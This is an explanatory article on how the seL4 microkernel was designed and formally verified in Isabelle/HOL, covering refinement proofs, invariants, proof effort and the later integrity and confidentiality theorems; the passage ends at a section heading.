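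It was reasonable to doubt that anyone could fully verify a practical kernel. According to Klein, industry still considered it intractable to prove the complete behaviour of about 10,000 lines of low-level code. A practical kernel also had to be fast. In a system built on a microkernel, programs constantly send each other messages through the kernel, so a slow kernel slows down the whole system. Kernel programmers get speed from shared data structures, pointer tricks and unsafe features of C, all of which complicate proofs.

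### Kernel objects and capabilities

In *OS Verification*, Tuch, Klein and Heiser argued that proof assistants had matured and kernels had shrunk enough to make verifying a production-quality system feasible. Their group in Sydney aimed for a verified kernel that ran within 10% of the speed of L4 on an ordinary embedded processor. After a pilot study of L4 in 2004, the group designed a new kernel.

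seL4 keeps most of its data in objects of a few kinds. A thread control block records the state of a thread, which is a sequence of instructions that takes turns on the processor. Programs meet at an endpoint to exchange messages. A frame is a block of memory that a program can use for its own data, and a CNode is a table of capabilities.

Programs cannot write to CNodes and refer to a capability by its position in one, so seL4 does not need special hardware of the kind PSOS had. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone illustrate the lookup with a call to send a message using the capability at hexadecimal address FA10. The kernel starts from the thread's control block, which leads to the thread's first CNode. Slot FA of that CNode holds a capability to a second CNode, and slot 10 of the second CNode holds the capability to the endpoint. If the slot is empty, the call fails.

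seL4's handling of kernel memory is more unusual. In L4, a program could keep creating threads until the kernel ran out of memory for its own records. Other designers had dealt with this by giving each program a fixed quota, which is inflexible, or by treating kernel memory as a temporary cache, which makes timing hard to predict. seL4 instead gives free memory to user programs as "untyped" capabilities. To create a thread, a program must supply the memory for the thread's control block, using an operation called retype.

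This leaves less to prove, because the team had to show that retype keeps objects apart but not that anyone divides the memory sensibly. Most kernel calls allocate nothing, so they can't fail for lack of memory. The user program that divides up memory is still part of the trusted computing base, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, but it can be verified separately.

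### A retype call step by step

Suppose a program that manages memory has an untyped capability for 4,096 bytes, from address 65,536 to 69,631. It has to create eight threads, each with a 512-byte control block. It calls retype on the capability, giving the object type, the number of objects and eight CNode slots for the new capabilities. In the design the team verified in 2009, the kernel then does the following.

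1. It checks that the capability is for untyped memory and that the eight slots are empty.
2. It checks that the objects fit. Eight times 512 is exactly 4,096, so a request for nine would fail here.
3. It checks that nothing made from this block still exists. For this it uses the capability derivation tree, which records which capability each capability came from. The untyped capability must have no children.
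4. It clears the memory and sets up control blocks at 65,536, 66,048 and so on up to 69,120. Each address is a multiple of 512, as seL4 requires for an object of that size.
5. It puts eight new capabilities in the slots and records them in the tree as children of the untyped one.

Most seL4 calls complete all their checks before changing any data. If a check fails, the kernel returns an error. Once the checks have passed, the remaining steps cannot fail. This structure helps the proof because the checks preserve every invariant by changing no data, and the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation.

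Suppose the program calls retype on the same block again and asks for a frame. With a frame it could write directly into the eight control blocks, for example to replace a thread's first CNode with a forged table of capabilities. Step 3 prevents this because the untyped capability now has eight children. The program must first revoke the untyped capability. As Cock, Klein and Sewell explain in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement*, revoking it removes all its children, including any the program has passed on to others, and prepares the memory for reuse.

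Step 3 is also very fast. The kernel stores the tree as a linked list with a capability's children directly after it, so it only needs to look at the next entry. It's not obvious that this is safe, since a pointer to an old object might remain anywhere in memory. The argument in *seL4* relies on three invariants:

- If an object is in use, some capability to it exists.
- Any capability to an object inside an untyped block descends from the capability for that block.
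- If one object refers to another, the kernel can find the first by starting from the second.

If the untyped capability has no children, the first two invariants imply that no object in the block is in use. The third implies that no other object still refers to one in the block, because the kernel must be able to trace any such reference back from an object that is in use. The kernel therefore needs only one comparison instead of a search of the whole memory, but the team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves the invariants. A conventional kernel needs similar bookkeeping whenever it frees memory, but the 2010 article *seL4* points out that its code would have to handle the difficult case in many places instead of one.

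### One operation at a time

Adding a thread to a queue takes several writes to memory. If the queue is a doubly linked list, in which each entry points to the next and the previous one, the forward and backward pointers are inconsistent until the last write. If other kernel code could run in between, the team would have to prove that all such code works correctly on a half-changed list and leaves it in a state from which the original operation can continue. Several of seL4's design choices avoid the need for these proofs.

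The proof covers a single processor core, so no other core can change the kernel's data while the kernel is using it. The kernel also has only one stack, the area of memory that tracks unfinished function calls. Many kernels have a stack for each thread and can pause one thread's system call midway to work on another's, but seL4 must finish or abandon a system call before it starts the next.

Interrupts, which are signals from devices and timers to the processor, could still break into a call, so seL4 keeps them switched off while the kernel runs. This is acceptable for most calls because they are short, but destroying a large object can take a long time, and a computer that controls a machine may need to respond sooner. During long operations, the kernel therefore checks at a few chosen points whether an interrupt is waiting. If one is, the kernel leaves the call completely, handles the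 interrupt and restarts the call, repeating all the call's checks. Interrupt handlers never run in the middle of another operation, so the proof does not have to cover that case.

The kernel uses the last remaining capability to the object, which the team calls a zombie, to record how far it has got in destroying the object. It doesn't keep this record in the program's own registers, because the program could alter them. If another program tries to destroy the same object, the kernel continues from where it stopped.

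The team also avoided VFiasco's difficulty with memory. seL4 keeps its own data in a region that is always present in every program's address space, so the kernel's reads and writes never cause a memory fault. The kernel contains only one device driver, a simple one for the timer.

Some of these choices had few drawbacks. L4 kernels already ran mostly without interruption because this made them faster on average, and newer ones for small devices used a single stack to save memory. But restricting the kernel to one core was a limitation, because it left the problem of parallel execution to later work on seL4.

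### A prototype in Haskell

Kernel developers usually start from the hardware and change the design whenever something turns out to be slow, while people who do proofs prefer to start from a clean model. The Sydney group included both and needed a language that both could use. They chose Haskell, a functional language in which a function's result depends only on its inputs and any change to shared data is explicit in the code.

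The developers wrote the kernel in Haskell and connected it to a simulator of an ordinary processor. The simulator ran compiled programs, passed their kernel calls to the Haskell code, and returned the results. This let the team try out software, including part of an operating system called Iguana, before the kernel existed on any real machine. While building software on the prototype, they found they needed an operation to swap capabilities in a single step, and they added it within hours.

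A tool translated the same Haskell code into Isabelle/HOL. To make this possible, the developers used only a subset of Haskell and did not rely on lazy evaluation, which delays a calculation until its result is needed. Functions in higher-order logic must return a result for every input, so the team had to prove that each kernel function terminates. The termination proofs exposed an obscure case in which sending a message, which was supposed to take constant time, could take arbitrarily long.

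The proof that the translated prototype matched a more abstract specification exposed other errors. One was a function for moving capabilities that was safe only in some of the cases where copying was safe. By 2007 this work had led to 109 changes in the abstract specification and 37 in the Haskell code. Elphinstone and colleagues took this as evidence that running the prototype had caught many small problems early. But in 2009 the team reported that a surprising number of the errors left in the tested prototype were simple typing mistakes.

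The 2009 paper also concludes that the Haskell prototype saved money. It reports that the prototype and the C code together took 2.2 person-years, compared with about six for an earlier L4 kernel from Karlsruhe. However, the comparison depends on which work is counted. Klein's survey gives six person-years for designing, implementing and validating seL4, including performance tests and porting two operating systems to it.

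### A provable subset of C

The Haskell version could not be the final product. Haskell programs depend on supporting software that is much larger than seL4 and would also need to be verified. That software also sometimes pauses a program to reclaim unused memory. The team therefore rewrote the kernel in C by hand, because translating it automatically would have lost most opportunities to make it faster. The proof that the team completed in 2009 is about the C code itself, so it does not assume that the rewriting was correct.

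The programmers and the proof team agreed on a subset of C that leaves out the following:

| Excluded feature | Reason |
|---|---|
| Taking the address of a local variable | The model keeps local variables separate from the rest of memory, so writing through a pointer can't change one |
| Expressions whose result depends on the order of function calls | C doesn't fix the order, so compilers may differ |
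| Calling a function through a pointer | seL4 didn't need it, and a proof would first have to establish which function runs |
| goto, and switch cases that run on into the next case | seL4 didn't need them |
| Unions, which use the same memory for different types of value | seL4 didn't use them directly |

The rule about local variables affected the programmers most. In C, a function often returns a large result by writing it to an address the caller supplies, usually that of a local variable. The seL4 programmers instead returned the whole structure or used a global variable.

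Kernels also pack several small values into one machine word. C has bitfields for this, but the team didn't trust the compiler to arrange the bits predictably, so they wrote a tool that generates the C code and an Isabelle proof that it is correct. On Arm processors, the generated code was smaller and faster than what the compiler produced for bitfields.

The subset still allows pointer arithmetic and casts between pointer types, both of which Verisoft's C0 prohibited. To support them, the team modelled memory as plain bytes. They then had to prove, for each use of a pointer, that it isn't null and is correctly aligned for its data type.

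The team tested the speed on a 532 MHz Arm processor. seL4 took 224 cycles to send a message one way, using optimised C code. OKL4, a commercial L4 kernel, took 206 cycles with hand-written assembly code and 756 with ordinary C. That made seL4 about 9% slower in this test than its fastest competitor on the same processor, within the team's target of 10%. The optimised code used only the permitted subset of C, but it was not yet part of the verified kernel in 2009. The team had verified it by 2014.

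## The 2009 proof that seL4's C code follows its specification

In July 2009, the Sydney group completed a proof that seL4's C code refines its abstract specification, which defines the effect of every kernel call in higher-order logic. Refinement means that the specification allows everything a user program can observe the code doing.

The abstract specification and the C code were too different to compare directly, so the team put the executable specification, the Isabelle translation of the Haskell prototype, between them. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one (the design proof) and that the C code refines the executable specification (the code proof). Refinement means that every behavior of the more concrete description is also possible in the more abstract one, so the two proofs together show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

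### One scheduler, three descriptions

The scheduler is the part of the kernel that decides which thread runs next. In the abstract specification it takes only a few lines:

```
schedule ≡
  do ts ← all_active_tcbs;
     t ← select ts;
     switch_to_thread t
  od
  OR switch_to_idle_thread
```

`all_active_tcbs` is the set of threads that are ready to run, and `select` picks any member of it. The last line also allows a switch to the idle thread, which does nothing and is always available. There is no scheduling policy at this level, so any choice of a ready thread is correct.

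The executable specification adds a policy. Every thread has a priority from 0 to 255, and each priority has its own queue:

```
for each priority, from 255 down to 0:
    for each thread in the queue for that priority:
        if the thread can run, switch to it and stop
        otherwise, take it out of the queue
switch to the idle thread
```

The queues contain no new information, because each thread's control block already records whether the thread can run. They only help the kernel find a ready thread quickly.

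The C code does the same search on linked lists. Each control block holds pointers to its neighbours in the queue, so the kernel can remove a thread from the middle of a queue by changing a few pointers. A flag in the control block records whether the thread is in a queue, so the code that changes a thread's priority doesn't have to search the queues to find out.

The rest of the kernel follows the same pattern. For example, the abstract specification represents the capability derivation tree as a function from each slot to its parent, while the executable specification uses a doubly linked list with extra markers. But the abstract specification defines exactly anything a user program depends on, such as error codes and the binary format of arguments, so a program that runs on one correct implementation will run on any other.

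### C code inside Isabelle

Isabelle proves theorems about terms of higher-order logic and can't reason about a C file directly, so the team's parser translates the C source into Simpl, a small programming language that the Verisoft project had defined inside Isabelle. Simpl has assignments, conditionals, loops, function calls and exceptions, and its rules define how each one changes the program's state. The state is a record with a field for each local variable and another for the global variables and memory. C statements that jump, such as return and break, become exceptions.

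The C standard leaves many operations undefined, and the parser puts guards in front of most of them. For a line that reads a field through a pointer, the result looks roughly like this:

```
C:      mdb = srcSlot->cteMDBNode;

Simpl:  Guard (the field's address is aligned and not null)
          mdb := the value in memory at that address
```

These checks exist only in the Simpl program, not in the compiled kernel. A false guard stops the Simpl program with a fault, and the team had to prove that this never happens. Other guards cover faults such as division by zero and shifts by too many bits. The team deliberately allowed integers to be turned into pointers, the one exception they made for something the C standard leaves undefined. The kernel does this when it manages page tables, and Klein and colleagues note that most compilers translate it as expected.

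The parser must also avoid making C more predictable than it is. Simpl doesn't allow function calls inside expressions, so the parser turns z = x + f(y) into tmp = f(y) followed by z = x + tmp. Suppose x is a global variable equal to 1, and f sets it to 5 and returns 2. The result is 3 if the program reads x first and 7 if it calls f first. C permits both, but the translation gives only 7. The parser therefore requires a proof that f changes no global variables, which Isabelle usually finds automatically.

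Memory in this model is a function from 32-bit addresses to bytes. If the integer 300 is stored at address 1000, the bytes from 1000 to 1003 are 44, 1, 0 and 0, and reading the integer means calculating 44 + 1 × 256. The model gives a clear meaning to code that treats an object as raw bytes, such as code that fills a region with zeros, but it makes ordinary proofs tedious. A write to address 1002 would change the integer at 1000, so for every write someone would have to prove that it didn't overlap any other object of interest.

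Tuch, Klein and Norrish solved this by adding a record of which type of object occupies each region of memory. The record exists only for the proof, and the C program can't read it. If two valid pointers refer to objects of different types, the objects can't overlap unless one is part of the other. A write to a thread control block therefore leaves every endpoint unchanged, and there is no need to compare addresses. In two case studies, they found that the detailed model added little work to the proofs.

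If the parser had misread some C construct, the team would have proved a theorem about a different program. In his talk *Ad hoc C*, Norrish (2014) called this part of the technology "worryingly ad hoc", but he credited a later proof about the compiled machine code with removing the worry.

### Nondeterminism and failure

The two specifications are written as functions in higher-order logic, not in Simpl. They follow a pattern from Haskell called the state monad, in which an operation takes a state and returns a result and a new state. Cock and colleagues extended this pattern in two ways for seL4.

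An operation returns a set of possible outcomes, which lets select leave a choice open. It also returns a flag for failure, meaning something like a kernel panic. The flag is separate because failures could disappear if they were represented by an empty set of outcomes. If an operation can either succeed with outcome A or panic, the combined set would be {A} ∪ {}, which is just {A}. With the flag, one failing path is enough to mark the whole operation as failing.

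The basic operations, started in state s, are:

| Operation | Possible outcomes (result, new state) | Failure flag |
|---|---|---|
| return a | (a, s) | False |
| get | (s, s) | False |
| put t | (no result, t) | False |
| select A | (a, s) for every a in A | False |
| fail | none | True |

Running f and then g means running g from every outcome of f, collecting all the results, and setting the flag if any run failed.

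A Hoare triple {P} f {Q} now means that if P holds of the starting state, Q holds of every possible outcome of f. Proofs of triples work backwards, as Hoare's own did. Take an operation that adds 1 to a counter, where the counter is the entire state:

```
do x ← get; put (x + 1) od
```

Suppose the counter must be at most 255 afterwards. The rule for put is that whatever should hold of the new state must hold of the value being stored, so x + 1 ≤ 255 must be true before the put. The rule for get replaces x with the current state s, which gives s + 1 ≤ 255, or s ≤ 254. This is the weakest precondition, the least one can assume and still be sure of the result. Each operation has one such rule, so a tool in Isabelle can apply them automatically. The user then has to prove only that the precondition they stated implies the one the tool calculated.

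For larger operations, exact weakest preconditions become enormous, so Cock and colleagues replaced them by hand with simpler ones. For example, their rule for overwriting the contents of an endpoint is that if all objects in memory and the new contents are valid, then all objects are valid afterwards. This precondition is stronger than necessary, because the old contents could be invalid without harm, but the rule fits on one line and the old contents are always valid in practice.

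The operation `fail` has no outcomes, so every Hoare triple about it is true. The team therefore had to prove separately that the kernel never executes `fail`.

### Forward simulation

Refinement means that, for every starting point and every sequence of system calls, page faults and interrupts, the more detailed system can produce only results that the more abstract system can also produce. There are infinitely many sequences, so the team used a well-known method that reduces the problem to checking single steps.

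The method requires a relation R that pairs each abstract state with the concrete states that represent it. For the capability derivation tree, R pairs a tree with the linked lists that encode it. One then proves three things:

1. The two systems start in related states.
2. If s and s′ are related and a concrete step takes s′ to t′, then some abstract step for the same event takes s to a state t that is related to t′.
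3. Related states look the same to user programs.

The condition on steps is called forward simulation, and it is easiest to see in a diagram:

```
abstract     s  ───────►  t
             │            │
             R            R
             │            │
concrete     s′ ───────►  t′
```

The left side and the bottom are given, and the proof has to supply t, the top and the right side. The states are related at the start and each event keeps them related, so by induction they are related after any number of events, and users see no difference between them. Every concrete run therefore has a matching abstract run.

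Suppose a network driver with priority 200 and a logger with priority 100 are ready to run, while a third thread, with priority 250, is waiting for a message but is still in a scheduler queue. The scheduler in the executable specification searches down from priority 255, removes the waiting thread from its queue, and switches to the network driver. The abstract specification allows a switch to the driver, the logger or the idle thread. The proof matches the executable step to the abstract step that selects the driver. That abstract step exists because the executable specification checked that the driver could run, and the same threads can run in related states. Removing the waiting thread from its queue needs no matching step because the abstract state has no scheduler queues.

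The proof works in one direction only, so the implementation need not exhibit every behaviour the abstract specification allows. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler choose the idle thread even when other threads are ready, so a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy it. Anyone who needs to know that seL4 respects priorities has to consult the executable specification, which the C code also refines.

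Between kernel calls, the model lets user programs change any memory they can access, in any way. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

### Why Hoare triples carry over to the code

Forward simulation lets Hoare triples proved about the abstract specification carry over to the C code. Suppose {P} call {Q} holds for a call in the abstract specification. Take a state s′ of the C code that represents an abstract state s in which P holds, and suppose the C code takes s′ to t′. By forward simulation, the abstract call can take s to some state t that t′ represents. The triple covers every outcome of the abstract call, so Q holds of t. If Q is about something users can see, such as the contents of their memory, it also holds of t′ itself.

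The triple has to hold for every abstract outcome because nobody knows in advance which one the code will match, so a vaguer specification allows fewer useful triples. For example, "the next thread to run has the highest priority" can't be proved of the abstract scheduler, so it can't be carried over to the code.

The design proof also shows that if the executable specification fails, the abstract one does too. The team proved that the abstract specification never fails, so the executable one never fails either.

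The proof allowed later proofs to use the specification, which is much smaller and simpler than the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that this reduced the work on seL4's security proofs by at least a factor of ten. Some properties do not automatically carry over from the specification to the code. Confidentiality, for instance, involves comparing two runs of the kernel, and the team had to change the specification before it would carry over.

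### Invariants

The simulation condition usually fails if s and s′ can be arbitrary states. For example, if a scheduler queue contained an address that held no thread control block, the check on whether that thread could run would read meaningless data. The proof therefore has to show that such states never arise, by finding an invariant that excludes them and proving that every kernel operation preserves it.

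The main invariant in seL4 is that every reference the kernel might use, whether in a capability, a queue or another object, points to an object of the expected type. Many programming languages guarantee something similar, but in seL4 memory changes its type while the system runs. A block that held thread control blocks can later hold frames, and if the kernel then followed a leftover reference, it would treat a user program's data as a control block. Most operations clearly preserve the invariant, and Isabelle could often prove this automatically. This is less obvious for the operations that delete objects and retype memory. Most of the other invariants exist because of these two, including the ones that let seL4 reuse a block of memory after checking that its capability has no children.

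When one thread calls another and waits for an answer, the kernel gives the receiver a reply capability, which works only once. Another invariant is that if a reply capability for a thread exists anywhere, that thread is waiting for a reply. This connects a slot in one program's capability table with the state of a thread that may belong to another program. An operation that made the waiting thread run again would break the invariant unless it also removed the capability. So the team had to check the invariant against all code that changes a thread's state and all code that creates, moves or deletes capabilities.

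The team added reply capabilities to the kernel after finishing a first version of the design proof. This changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify, or 17% of the effort up to then. It took so long because the existing proofs relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and the kernel creates and deletes reply capabilities during ordinary messages.

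Some invariants are easy to state but don't hold all the time. Every insertion into a doubly linked list briefly breaks the list's invariant, so the proof has to track where the invariant fails and where the code restores it.

The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the design proof, or about 6.4 person-years. That is more than half of all the proof work specific to seL4. Cock and colleagues say this is because almost every feature in a microkernel depends on almost every other, so each invariant needs a proof for nearly every operation. Based on this one kernel, they hypothesize that the effort grows quadratically with kernel size, since a kernel twice the size would have about twice as many invariants and operations, and so about four times as many proofs. The effort of comparing the two specifications grows only in proportion to their size.

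Finding the right invariants was also hard. The team started with the simplest ones it thought would be enough, and more than once discovered after several thousand lines of proof that some operation needed a stronger one. Cock and colleagues recommend starting with the strongest invariant one expects to be able to prove. The kernel's programmers were a good source, since they usually knew the invariants already and could explain why some check was unnecessary. These conversations, which were possible without a proof but became necessary because of it, exposed several security holes.

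### From the executable specification to C

*Mind the Gap*, by Winwood, Klein and colleagues, describes how the team avoided proving any invariants about the C code. Its example is the function cteMove, which moves a capability from one table slot to another. Each slot also holds the links that place the capability in the capability derivation tree's doubly linked list. Suppose slots X, Y and Z are consecutive in the list and the kernel moves the capability in Y to an empty slot W. The function copies Y's capability and links into W, clears Y, and then makes X's forward link and Z's backward link point to W.

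The executable specification does this in almost the same order as the C code, but it checks that a slot's address isn't null every time before updating the slot's links. The C code makes this check for X and Z, which may not exist if Y is at one end of the list. It skips the check for Y and W to save time, so the proof has to show that these two addresses are never null.

The function starts by reading Y's links through a pointer, and the parser has put a guard there. The proof that the guard holds uses work the team had already done:

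1. The matching line of the executable specification fails if there is no capability slot at Y's address.
2. The executable specification never fails, as the design proof showed, so there is a slot at that address.
3. By two of the invariants, no object is at address zero and every object is aligned. The address therefore satisfies the guard.

The team had to prove each assertion in the executable specification only once, in the design proof, and could assume it in the code proof.

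The code proof also depended on dividing functions into small pieces. If the first line of the C function matches the first line of the specification, and the rest matches the rest, then the whole function matches. Trying to prove cteMove all at once produces a statement 377 lines long, which grows to 800 lines when Isabelle fills in the specification's definitions. The line-by-line proof is 25 lines long. The team had 518 functions to verify and managed three or four per person per week, without anyone needing to understand the whole kernel.

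Functions were hard to verify for different reasons in the two proofs. Deleting a capability is by far the most complicated operation in seL4's design, but its C code closely resembles the specification, so the code proof was straightforward. The code proof was much harder for a simpler function, which clears several objects at once by filling a region of memory with a single value. This function ignores the boundaries between objects, so the typed view of memory helped little.

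### Effort and bugs

The complete proof, with its libraries and automatically generated parts, has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It took about 20 person-years, compared with the 2.2 that the team reports for writing the kernel. About nine of the 20 went into general tools and libraries, including the C parser and the memory model. The other 11 were specific to seL4:

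| | Design proof | Code proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof | About 110,000 | About 55,000 |
| Person-years | 8 | Just under 3 |
| Bugs found by the proof | About 250, in the two specifications | 144, in the C code |
| Changes to make the proof easier | About 250, in the two specifications | 54 in the C code and 44 in the specifications |

Klein and colleagues expect that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years, because the tools now exist. They put the cost of the kernel and its proof at 362 dollars per line of code. The industry's rule of thumb is 1,000 dollars per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. Their first paper gave the industry figure as 10,000 dollars, which they later called "an embarrassing typo". The corrected comparison still favours the proof, but a rule of thumb about other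 products is weak evidence.

Most of the bugs in the specifications were typos and copy-and-paste mistakes. There were far more of them in the abstract specification than in the executable one, because the abstract specification can't be run and so had never been tested. Cock and colleagues also count about ten conceptual errors, such as missing checks on a user program's input, and side effects in the middle of an operation that broke an invariant. Any of these conceptual errors, and most of the typos, could have led to a crash or a security hole.

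The team had already removed the design mistakes before it reached the C code, so none of the bugs that the code proof found was a flawed algorithm. A typical bug involved the interrupt controller on Arm processors, which returns the value 255 when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the kernel handled this correctly, but one line checked for zero instead and would have treated "no interrupt" as interrupt number 255.

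The 16 bugs found without the proof turned up in student projects and during work on a version for Intel processors. Winwood and colleagues explain that the team had done no intensive testing of the C code because it planned to verify the code. The Haskell prototype allows a fairer comparison of testing and proof, since the team had tested it relatively well before the design proof exposed more mistakes.

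### What follows from the theorem

A slide from the team's 2009 conference talk, *seL4*, announces a microkernel with "0 bugs" and an asterisk. The asterisk leads to the words "conditions apply". The conditions are that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the kernel's start-up code all work correctly. If they do, the following are true of seL4's C code:

| Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|
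| It never follows a null or misaligned pointer | Every use of a pointer has a guard, and the team proved every guard |
| It has no buffer overflows | All array accesses stay within bounds, and all pointers lead to objects of the right type |
| It never divides by zero or does anything else that the team's model of C treats as an error | These operations have guards too |
| Every kernel call returns | The team proved termination, which was difficult only for deleting capabilities |
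| Malformed or malicious arguments can't crash it | The abstract specification defines a response to every argument, and the code can do nothing else |
| Attackers can't make it run their own code in kernel mode | No step in the abstract specification allows this |

The 2010 article *seL4* adds that the kernel never leaks memory or frees memory still in use, though it attributes this partly to the kernel's design. The kernel also can't run out of memory, although user programs can.

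Programmers normally look for these faults one at a time, and they keep finding new ones in mainstream kernels. The seL4 proof rules out all of them together, along with any attack that depends on the C code departing from the specification, including kinds of attack nobody has thought of yet.

The theorem does not show that the specification describes the kernel people want. Klein and colleagues imagine a cynic objecting that the code now has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They largely accept this, but the specification is easier to check than the code, because in Isabelle it is about a third of the length of the translated C and uses sets and trees where the code uses pointers. They also responded by proving further properties of the specification, starting with integrity.

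The theorem also does not cover anything that the specification leaves out, such as how long a call takes and what a program could learn from the timing. It does not cover the programs that run on the kernel either. Every kernel call returns, but a faulty device driver can still halt the rest of the system unless another program can restart the driver.

The proof also left out about 1,200 of the 8,700 lines of C code, which start the kernel, so it covered about 7,500. Nor did it cover the optimised code for sending messages. When the team later verified that code, they found a few bugs in rare cases. Fixing them required extra checks, which raised the time for a message from 224 cycles to 259, and further work brought it back down to 227.

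## Proofs of security and of the compiled code, 2010 to 2014

seL4's C code does only what its specification allows, but the specification itself might allow a security hole. Klein, Murray and colleagues, in *Provable Security*, describe two such holes in the specification that the team had already used for its proof. One let a program turn a read-only capability to a thread into one that also allowed writing. The other let a program change an object's state with a capability that was supposed to be read-only. The designers had once planned systems that needed these rights, then found better designs without them and stopped paying attention to how the kernel enforced them. The team removed the rights from the kernel and repaired the proof in less than a person-week.

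Over the next few years, the team proved that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, and extended the guarantee from the C code to the machine code.

### A policy for two partitions

In textbook models of access control, a capability names one object and allows changes only to that object. In seL4, sending a message can change the endpoint, the states of the sending and receiving threads, and the receiver's message buffer. A model on paper can omit these extra changes, but a proof about real code has to cover them. The team had twice tried to prove directly that seL4 follows a textbook model. Both attempts ran into trouble because one kernel call corresponds to several steps in the model, and capabilities can move or disappear between those steps.

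In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues compare the kernel with a fixed policy, which is a graph that labels every thread and object and lists the rights each label has over the others. A running system can have hundreds of thousands of capabilities, but its policy may need only a few labels.

The following system with two partitions is based on an example in the team's 2013 paper on confidentiality, *seL4*. Intake collects reports from a network, and Vault stores them alongside confidential records. Intake writes each report to a page of memory that Vault can read but not write, then sends Vault a notification. The page has Intake's label, and the notification endpoint has Vault's.

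| Label | Rights over Intake | Rights over Vault |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | All | Send notifications |
| Vault | Read | All |

Under the integrity theorem, if the kernel's state matches the policy, a kernel call can change only what the policy allows the calling program to change. A call from Vault changes nothing in Intake, because Vault has only read rights there. When Intake sends a notification to a waiting thread in Vault, the kernel may put the message in that thread's registers and set the thread running, but it may not change the thread's page tables. These limits hold regardless of what code the partitions run.

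The theorem covers one call. It extends to any number of calls because a sequence of authorised changes is itself authorised, as long as the state still matches the policy after each call. A second theorem, authority confinement, guarantees that the state does.

### Why authority cannot grow

A state matches a policy if every right in the state is also in the graph. Most rights come from capabilities, but some don't. For example, a program can read a page that its page tables already map, and a thread waiting to finish sending a message can still do so because the kernel doesn't check its capability again.

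Vault adds nothing to the graph when it copies its capability to the shared page or creates an object from its own free memory. The copy has at most the rights of the original and goes into one of Vault's own tables, so the graph already contains Vault's right to read Intake. The new object has Vault's label, and Vault already has every right over itself.

If Vault could send Intake a capability to its records in a message, Intake would gain a right to read Vault that the policy doesn't include. The Grant right allows such transfers, so the theorem requires that no partition has it over another. The theorem also requires that the running program doesn't have complete control of another partition. A program that could overwrite another's registers could make it do anything, so giving the two separate labels would be pointless.

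The requirement about control applies only to the running program, which matters because many systems need a trusted program with wide powers. The group had designed a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different levels of secrecy. A large Linux system carries the data, and a small manager replaces Linux with a fresh copy whenever the user switches networks. The theorem limits what Linux can do, so nobody has to verify its code. The manager has access to both networks, so someone has to verify separately that it doesn't abuse this access.

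Sewell and colleagues found no violation of integrity during the proof and did not have to change the kernel. However, they found that one shortcut for calling a server and waiting for its reply gave the client so much authority that the client and server needed the same label. A system therefore could not use this shortcut between programs that distrust each other.

Working on the abstract specification made the proof much easier. When a program deletes one of its capabilities, the C code may have to change a linked-list pointer stored next to another program's capability. The abstract specification uses a tree instead, in which the deletion affects only the program's own entries.

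### Comparing two runs

Comparing the state before and after a call can reveal an unauthorised write but not an unauthorised read. If a number in Intake changes from 5 to 7, the 7 could have come from the network or from a confidential record. Determining which requires considering what would have happened if the record had been different.

Noninterference defines this precisely by comparing two runs of the system. The runs start from states that differ only in Vault's secret data, for example a record that is 0 in one and 1 in the other. If Intake's data is the same in both runs no matter how many steps the system takes, no information about the record has reached Intake.

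The team works out which flows of information to allow from the access policy. Vault can read Intake, so information may flow from Intake to Vault. Vault can't change anything that Intake can see, so no information may flow back. The scheduler gets a partition of its own, which may send information to all the others because a program can tell that it is running. No other partition may send information to the scheduler, since otherwise it could pass secrets from any partition to any other. The theorem then has roughly this form for each partition P:

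```
If    two states look the same to P, to the scheduler, and to every
      partition that may pass information to P within n steps,
then  they still look the same to P after n steps.
```

The phrase "within n steps" allows for information that travels through an intermediary. For example, a policy might let a secret partition send documents to a censor, and let the censor send approved text to a public partition, without letting the secret partition send anything directly to the public one.

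To prove the theorem, the team showed that no single step can make the two runs look different to P. If Vault is running, no difference can appear in Intake, because the integrity theorem guarantees that nothing in Intake changes. If Intake is running, the kernel might read something about Vault and reveal it in the result of a call. For instance, when Intake sends a notification, the kernel has to check whether a thread in Vault is waiting for it. The team proved that Intake gets the same result either way, which was among the hardest parts of the work.

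When the kernel switches partitions, it must also leave no data from the old partition where the new one can read it. On Arm processors, seL4 kept information about the current thread in a page of memory that every thread could read. The proof had to show that neither this page nor the processor's registers held leftover data after a switch.

The theorem assumes that all programs are malicious, work together and know the code of the whole system. Even if an attacker controls the software in Vault, that software can't send the record to Intake through any channel that the model includes.

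### How refinement can leak one bit

The integrity theorem carries over from the specification to the C code by refinement. With confidentiality this can fail, as Klein and colleagues show with a tiny example. Suppose the specification sets a variable v1 in Intake to either 0 or 1 and leaves the choice open. The code makes the choice using v2, a secret variable in Vault that is 0 or 1:

```
if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;
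```

| Secret v2 | Values of v1 that the specification allows | Value of v1 that the code sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The code refines the specification, because it sets v1 only to values the specification allows. The specification seems to keep v2 secret, since it allows the same values of v1 in both cases. But anyone who can read v1 in the running program can work out v2.

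*Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, avoids this problem with a stricter definition, which requires every possible result of one run to look the same to Intake as every possible result of the other. The specification above fails this test because one run could set v1 to 0 and the other could set it to 1. If a specification passes, so does any code that refines it, because the code's possible results are a subset of the specification's.

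The drawback is that the specification can't leave open any choice that a program can see. seL4's abstract specification left several open, including which thread runs next. The team replaced each of these choices with a placeholder that they could fill in two ways. One restores the original free choice, and the other makes the same choice as the executable specification. The team proved confidentiality for the second version, after proving again that the C code refines it. They kept the first version because it is simpler to reason about and allows other designs.

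The stricter definition also helped the team find leaks. Wherever the kernel made a visible choice using data missing from the abstract specification, the specification left that choice open, and the proof failed until the team dealt with it.

### The conditions for confidentiality

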